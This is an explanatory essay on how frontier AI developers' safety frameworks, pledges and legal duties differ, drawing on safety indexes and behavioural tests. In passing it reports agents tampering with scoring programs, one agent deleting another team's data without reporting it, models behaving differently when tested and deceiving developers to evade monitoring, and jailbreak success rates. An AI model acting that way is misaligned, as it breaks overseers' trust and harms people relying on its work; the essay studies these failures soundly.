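# Why AI developers differ in ethical standards, and whether a democratic public council should oversee them

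## What do AI developers promise, and what does the law require of them?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They write most of their own rules on how they test their models, when they release them, whether they sell them to armies and how much they tell the public. These rules differ a good deal between companies, and some people have proposed that a council of ordinary citizens should oversee the work. Judging that proposal requires knowing what the companies have promised and what the law already makes them do.

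The main American frontier developers are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta (the owner of Facebook). Mistral is French, and the leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter, and which the company cannot take back once released.

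Lawmakers have used computing power to define which AI developers and models their rules cover. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law firm Steptoe explains that the European Union uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and that the European Commission can also designate a model below that. However, a company that learned to train with less computation could build a very capable model under either threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from January 2027.

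### Four kinds of promise

A developer's ethical standards are what it says it will and will not do, and what it does in practice. Developers' statements about their standards take four forms.

A **safety framework** is a developer's published rules for testing a model for dangerous abilities and responding if it has them. The dangers are usually help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models when one reaches a stated danger threshold. Some companies have since loosened theirs.

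A **model constitution** states the values and rules that a developer trains its model to follow. Anthropic uses that name; OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Unlike a safety framework, which governs the company's conduct, a constitution governs the model's conduct, such as which requests it refuses and whose instructions it follows when a business customer and the person typing want different things. Nobody can tell from the document alone how well the training worked.

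A **usage policy** binds customers and may forbid them to use the model to design weapons or to track people without their consent. The company enforces the policy by monitoring accounts and closing those that break it, and it can agree different terms with some customers, such as a defence ministry. For an open-weight model, the company can only set terms in a licence, because it cannot see what people do with their own copies.

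The last form is the **pledge to a government**. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack each major new model before release to find flaws, to share what they learned about risks, to protect unreleased model parameters from theft, and to make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-made audio and images, to publish their models' abilities and limits, to research social harms such as bias, and to build AI for problems like cancer and climate change. The text contained no danger thresholds or penalties.

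In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included all five American developers above, Mistral, and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The pledge let the companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

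### One model, from first test to release

To see how a framework works, suppose a company called Larkspur is building a model called L-4 and follows the procedure in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with EU law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that its safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

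Larkspur's staff begin by writing the framework. They divide each risk into tiers. In biology, the first tier might be a model that explains textbook material, and the second a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen. They decide how much risk is acceptable and what safeguards each tier needs. Samwald and colleagues require them to justify these choices and to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The framework must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead. Larkspur may answer that outsiders have no influence except through the results of independent evaluations.

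Once training starts, engineers run quick automated tests at points Larkspur has chosen in advance, such as each time the computing power spent on L-4 doubles. In the third round, L-4's score on questions about growing viruses jumps, so the safety team begins a full assessment, which the company would have had to complete anyway before putting the model on the market. The team lists the ways L-4 could do serious harm, writes a scenario for each, runs harder tests and estimates the risk. Outside testers, including a government institute, may take part, usually by agreement with the company.

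Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability before release. A test that finds no dangerous ability therefore still needs interpreting, and Larkspur's own staff do that.

Suppose the team cannot rule out that L-4 has reached the second tier. Larkspur's managers compare the estimate with the company's own criteria and find the current risk unacceptable. Engineers add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens and tighten the security around L-4's parameters, and the team repeats the full assessment. Several real companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Larkspur's team finds the remaining risk acceptable in the second assessment, management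 approves, and L-4 goes on sale. If L-4 had failed again, Larkspur would have had to keep working on the safeguards or hold the model back, though the company itself sets the criteria for failure.

After release, the company monitors how people use L-4. It reviews its framework at least once every 12 months and can also rewrite it. Samwald and colleagues ask for a changelog that explains how and why the text changed, and the California Legislature requires a published justification within 30 days of any material change. Neither requires the company to get permission first. If a rival releases a stronger model and Larkspur's managers conclude that their second tier was too cautious, they can relax it as long as they explain the change. A European regulator could object that the new framework was no longer "state-of-the-art", as the Code requires, but a Californian official could not object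 on that ground.

So one company wrote the threshold, ran the test, judged the result and kept the power to revise the rule. One argument for this arrangement is that the people who built L-4 know it best, and testing methods change so quickly that a fixed official test could be out of date within months. But a promise to stop at a threshold then depends largely on the company's willingness to find that it has reached one.

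### What the law adds

Three American states and the EU have written parts of this procedure into law. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take much of their wording from California's SB 53, including its thresholds for training compute (10^26 operations) and revenue. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits.

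| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | No |
| New York State Legislature, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | January 2027; framework duty from January 2028 | 72 hours | From January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | No |

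All three state laws require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside testers, but the laws don't specify any threshold or a minimum number of testers. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses only internally. SB 53 and SB 315 also protect employees who report dangers, but only those whose job includes handling the risk of serious incidents.

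Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only California's attorney general can seek the fine. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. For the smallest company in the "large" class, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A strict, specific framework also gives the attorney general more to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to keep its framework vague.

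Developers have to report only a narrow set of incidents, though the deadlines look tight, especially in New York and Illinois, where the reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts as an incident if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the California Legislature defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers and did $10 million of damage, the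 developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer.

Of the requirements in the three laws, the Illinois audit moves furthest from letting developers judge themselves. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The public can learn from the report whether the company kept its own rules, but not whether those rules were good. The company may also redact the report before publishing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, California legislators dropped a similar requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue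 threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

EU law applies to more companies. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against theft and intrusion.

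Companies may follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the four Chinese developers are not on the list. They have the same duties for any model they put on the EU market but must prove compliance some other way. The Code adds details that the Act leaves open. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the example of a two-day deadline for reporting incidents that affect critical infrastructure. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it.

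None of the state laws lets an official stop a release because a model is too dangerous. Of the four authorities, only the European Commission can restrict a model's sale. The state laws also barely regulate constitutions and usage policies. A developer must publish its general restrictions on use, but it may choose them freely, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. These laws therefore leave each company to decide whether to sell a model to the army.

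Citizens have a very small part in this. In the three states, a member of the public may report an incident. Samwald and colleagues recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but only in the Code's preamble, outside its list of commitments. A public council would go much further, as a standing body of ordinary citizens with a formal role in decisions about AI development. A citizens' assembly is usually temporary. Its organisers choose members by lottery, a method called sortition, and usually balance the draw by age, sex, region and education so that the group mirrors the population. The group hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. A lay member is someone on an oversight body who does not belong to the profession or industry it oversees. Lay members can be chosen by lottery, but on most existing bodies they are appointed.

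## How much do their standards differ?

Researchers have compared developers by grading what the companies write, checking how much evidence they publish that they keep their promises, and testing how their models behave. Anthropic and OpenAI rank near the top by all three methods. The order of the others varies more, and even the leaders score poorly against the standards the researchers set.

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and covers nine companies, including every developer introduced above except Moonshot.

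### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- Current harms (9): how its models do on safety tests, how it handles privacy and serious incidents, and what it does for armies.
- Safety frameworks (4): how good its published rules are.
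- Existential safety (4): its plans and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): what it publishes about its models, which voluntary commitments it has joined, and how it lobbies on safety laws.

Most of the evidence was public. The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew. Most of these experts are academics, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing.

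The reviewers had no fixed weights to follow, so a reviewer could decide that a single terrible incident outweighed several good test results. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers on the American school scale (A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed.

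| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
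| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades seem to be rounded down. OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Any score below 0.7 is an F, and xAI fell just short of that cutoff while Mistral was far below it. The three failing companies come from three continents. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh.

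The top four companies stay in the same order if the existential safety grades are left out, as a reader who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is overblown might prefer. Anthropic's other five grades are C+, B-, B-, B and B+, or 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.80. The same calculation gives OpenAI 2.26, Google DeepMind 2.14 and Meta 1.26. Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai, but averaging the letter grades for all six domains also puts it ahead, because letter grades hide fractions and the two companies' published scores are only 0.01 apart.

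No reweighting of the six domains would reverse the order of the top four companies based on these letter grades. In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead there, so a reader who cared about almost nothing else could rank OpenAI first. The weights matter more lower in the ranking, where Meta's grade for current harms is worse than Z.ai's and Alibaba's.

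### What the grades stand for

Some of the differences are simply in what each company has published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not, though Mistral and Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish one. Mistral signed the European code, so it may have a framework that only the AI Office can see. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Anthropic publishes both its model constitution and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. OpenAI publishes a constitution, xAI has released some system prompts, and the other six companies publish neither.

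The companies differ almost as clearly in their testing. The top three document how they look for dangerous abilities and pay outsiders to find flaws. Meta ranks just below them. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, which included no data on whether its models could do AI research. Of the five lowest-ranked companies, all but xAI and Meta gave the reviewers almost nothing to assess.

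But the leaders share some large gaps. None of the nine ran a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial compares how well people do at a dangerous task when they have access to a model with how well a group without it does. Almost no company lets a truly independent party review its safety tests. Only OpenAI explained how the timing of outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing ended only after the model had been widely used inside the company. It's quite possible that others do the same and haven't said so.

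The reviewers also considered what companies had done, so a good policy did not guarantee a good grade. Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company. xAI got its F for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to mass-produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. The industry did worst on existential safety, where the highest grade was D+. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for it, and gave them some credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

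The grades are least informative about military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use, while xAI and Mistral were already seeking defence work. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticised the company partly over a reported link between its model and a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, but credited its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

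In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) calls this the contradiction at the heart of the index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic still has the best grade for current harms, a B-, because that grade also covers safety tests, privacy and watermarks. This makes it a poor guide to which company is most careful about war.

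### Scoring the promises

A narrower study tests whether the index's ranking stays the same when people score by checklist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies and ignores everything else they published. The researchers, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing it, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. A firm promise such as "we will pause" scores higher than a loose one such as "we may consider pausing".

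Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low, but the benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues note that AI risk management is young. It is more telling that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best provision any of the 12 had written on each criterion.

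The companies' standards are weakest on who can block a decision. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they used words like "severe" that a company can later interpret to suit itself. Companies score higher in this ranking if they are precise, but laws such as California's give them a reason to stay vague.

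A high score shows only that a company has written the commitments down. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. xAI had also removed the specific danger thresholds in an earlier draft from the final version, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. Stelling and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, which is that SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced.

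### Scoring the evidence

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether companies could show that they had kept their promises. They broke the eight pledges of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models before release. They looked for proof in documents that the 16 signatories had themselves published by the end of 2024. A company got no point for a question without such proof, even if it had done the work.

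OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0% and Google 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model parameters from theft, though some may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. It's harder to excuse the eight that scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because people need to know about a reward for it to attract reports. No company satisfied the researchers that it had supported efforts to help citizens understand AI's abilities, limits and effects on them.

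| Company | Index score (A = 4.0) | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | White House pledges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 49% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 12% | 76.7% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 15% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 16% | Not a signatory |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second among these five in every column, though their order reverses on the pledges. Meta ranks above Google DeepMind only on frameworks, by a single point. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more explicitly to working out how a disaster could happen, while Google DeepMind leaves itself more room with phrases like "if deemed necessary". The index's reviewers could also credit Google DeepMind for research and testing that its framework never mentions.

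The governance column places xAI above Google DeepMind, but the index gives xAI an F for governance and Google DeepMind a C-. The two projects define governance differently. SaferAI's researchers assessed who makes and checks decisions under the framework, while the index's reviewers assessed legal structure and whistleblowing.

The pledge scores require the most careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other actions undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The index's reviewers, who could consider outcomes, marked Meta down over children's safety and cited a jury finding of $375 million. Most companies also got full marks on watermarking audio and images, often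 because they made no models that produce either. Some questions were also hard to score. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and disagreed on 117 of 480 before discussing them.

### Testing the models

Documents can't show whether a model will help someone build a bomb. Several groups published tests of how models respond to such requests in the first days of December 2026. One is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, from a company that tests and ranks AI models. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's index. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines five sets of questions into one score. Some requests are harmful, and others are harmless but concern the same subject. A model raises its score by refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything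 would score highest.

The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, and the size of that weight can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. If refusals count double, A scores about 83 and B about 88. If they count five times as much, A scores about 89 and B about 87. No technical method can settle which weight is right, because that depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a useless one.

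Artificial Analysis avoided some other disputes by including only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer. The test therefore covers a fairly narrow minimum, and a good result is weak evidence about a developer's wider ethics. Artificial Analysis worked out its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models themselves.

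Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is broader, with 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

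That fits the order in the documentary rankings, but results vary widely among Google's own models. Its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, according to Gray Swan. Google presumably has one set of published standards, yet its models' cheating rates differ almost eightfold. The gap between companies is much smaller on requests for help with biological weapons. A single attempt to get past the safeguards succeeded 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

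Others have found a similar split, which is useful support because one of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model had held, while those on an xAI model and a Google model were each broken for under $300.

Behaviour is still an imperfect guide to standards. A developer's model may behave well because the developer cares more or because its engineers are more skilled, and test results don't show which. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a low rate of cheating may partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

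### How far can anyone trust the rankings?

The people who graded the companies for the index are not neutral about AI. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and in the Future of Life Institute's summary he calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and companies are graded partly on how they respond to proposed regulation. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that sincerely considers such fears exaggerated will lose marks.

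This matters less for the top of the ranking than for the bottom. Dropping the existential safety column leaves the top four in place, as the sum above showed, though reviewers with shared worries could also be harsher in the other five columns. The framework study is only a partial check, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence in its own frameworks domain. The study of the White House pledges is a better check, because it took its questions from the wording of the pledges and still put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. But it did not score xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company, so the bottom of the ranking depends much more on the judgment of seven people.

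Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, and they are also four of the bottom five. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and it can raise other scores because the survey asks about whistleblowing and internal testing. Not answering probably explains little of the gap, though. Z.ai answered and still finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. Leaving out the information-sharing scores also keeps the top four in the same order and leaves xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral at the bottom. Nobody can rule out that a company that didn't answer does good work in private. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that what companies officially report is true.

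Chinese companies have less reason to publish voluntary promises, because Chinese law requires security assessments before some AI services launch and lets regulators suspend a service or fine its provider up to 5% of turnover. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules for this reason, but they still described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That seems fair as a judgment of a company's initiative, but it is less fair as a measure of how safe the company's products are, because a rule that the state enforces may protect people better than a promise that the company can rewrite.

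Mistral's supporters can object that the index penalises open-weight models, and they have a point about some indicators. One is whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the parameters. Tests of behaviour raise a similar problem. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer has added, but runs open models without separate safety filters. This matches how an attacker would use an open model, but is unfair as a test of how it would behave in a hospital or bank that installed a filter. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models also fared worst in Gray Swan's tests.

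However, open models also differ widely from one another. Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at Berkeley, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 open-weight models acting as agents. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. On average the models complied in about 15% of single runs, but 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries. So a developer that releases a model's parameters still has a great deal of control over how readily the model does harm, at least until someone retrains it.

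Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models and score more than twice as high as Mistral, so openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's grades either. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, complains more broadly that the American debate about AI safety is a cover for his rivals' "negligence". He may be right about the rivals, several of whom have weakened their pause commitments. But Mistral could publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy without closing any of its models, and by June 2026 it had published neither.

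## Why do the standards differ?

Nobody has established why Anthropic earns a C+ and Mistral an F. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the top three companies might lead because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on AI the longest. He declined to guess which. Other possible explanations include the leaders' beliefs, the customers, the openness of the models, the threat of lawsuits and pressure from staff.

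| Explanation | Why it might matter | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' beliefs | A chief executive who fears a catastrophe has a reason to spend money on preventing one | Companies whose leaders warn about AI score higher |
| Business model and customers | A bank wants a predictable product, while some consumers want a chatbot with few limits | Companies that sell mainly to businesses score higher |
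| Open or closed weights | A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded | Companies with closed models score higher |
| Money and experience | Safety teams cost a lot and take years to build | Rich, long-established companies score higher |
| Home-country law and politics | Companies do what their own government demands or rewards | Companies from one country score alike, and strict countries do best |
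| Lawsuits | Damages make harm expensive | Companies that face many lawsuits become more careful |
| Staff pressure | Good researchers are scarce and can leave | Standards are higher where staff can credibly threaten to go |

### Testing the explanations on pairs

If two companies are subject to the same cause but score very differently, that cause can't fully explain their scores. It may still have an effect, because a difference between the companies could outweigh it.

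Anthropic and xAI are both American and both keep their leading models closed, yet they are 2.01 points apart on the index, 86% of the gap between the first company and the last. Therefore, neither home country nor closed weights can explain most of the ranking.

The same pair counts against the idea that worried leaders run careful companies. Musk warned in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, and he later supported SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California. Yet reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and described a gap between Musk's statements and his company's actions.

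Leaders' beliefs still explain some of the difference. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies hold the top three places. Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks, came last. A leader's disbelief in these risks may therefore be a more reliable sign of weak standards than fear of them is of strong ones.

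Standards differ partly because fear can justify opposite decisions. In a podcast quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, Altman criticised AI builders who talk of a 25% chance of destroying the world and then race ahead so that "those bad guys" don't get there first. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. The case of xAI supports her argument, since Musk's opinions would have been a very bad guide to what his company did.

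xAI's models are closed and DeepSeek's are open, but their scores differ by only 0.18 points, so closing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a better score. The two companies scored similarly for different reasons. xAI has published a safety framework but lost many marks for the harm that Grok did, while DeepSeek has published almost nothing for reviewers to assess.

Mistral finished last despite working under the EU's strict AI law, which is limited evidence that a strict law at home isn't enough either. The evidence is limited because the EU AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute also stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, while companies were still preparing for deadlines in European and American law. It found that the five companies with frameworks published fuller versions as those deadlines approached. The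 law probably does raise standards, including at companies based in countries with weaker laws.

Mistral doesn't fit the customer explanation either. Like Anthropic, it sells mostly to businesses and governments. But armies bring in 10–15% of its revenue, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has promised defence customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". A customer who wants that won't reward a supplier for watching how people use the model. So what customers want may matter more than whether they are businesses.

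Meta's rise from sixth to fourth in half a year helps show why standards differ, because Mark Zuckerberg still controls the company, and it is still American and roughly as rich as it was in December 2025. Meta rose partly because xAI and Z.ai, which both had a D then, have since dropped below that grade. But Meta's own grade also improved from D to D+, and reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after it reshuffled its leadership. In April 2026 it published a new framework that covers loss of control.

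That suggests managers below the owner were a cause, but other changes could also have contributed. Krishan counts Meta among the companies with closed models, whereas Meta had released its earlier Llama models openly. Legal deadlines were approaching, and a jury had made the $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety.

### Money, experience and lawsuits

The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, which is good evidence that experience affects standards. Money may matter too, since Mistral has far less than its American rivals. However, Anthropic started in 2021 and outscores OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are much older. Meta and Alibaba are enormous companies, and neither reaches a C.

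Inexperience also doesn't explain the change in scores over time well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06. A year later, xAI's score had fallen by about half, even though the company had more experience. The two xAI scores aren't strictly comparable, because the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use and xAI had stopped answering the survey, but it's still hard to see how inexperience could account for a fall.

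The effect of lawsuits is harder to test because they usually follow harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to hurt themselves, yet these companies rank second and third. A company with hundreds of millions of users will attract more lawsuits than a small one that takes the same care. Litigation can also make a company more secretive, because the other side can use a frank document about a model's dangers in court. A case in Florida may provide a better test. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the state asked a judge in autumn 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. If the state wins, the court could change how OpenAI develops its models as well as what it pays.

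Nine companies are too few to separate these causes statistically. A standard regression on seven causes would need to estimate eight numbers, one for each cause and one for the baseline, from nine scores. With only one spare observation, the model would fit almost any set of scores well, even random ones. Adding corporate structure as an eighth cause would make the fit perfect but meaningless. The causes also occur together. Mistral is young, comparatively poor, open and led by a sceptic about catastrophe, and nobody can tell which of these matters most. The nine companies also aren't independent of one another, because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

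### The split that produced Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and in June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, had helped lead GPT-3's development but left in December 2020. Several colleagues also left, including his sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021.

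At the time, OpenAI announced that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and that he and his colleagues expected their new project to involve more research and less product development. By this account, the two sides wanted to do different work but did not disagree about ethics.

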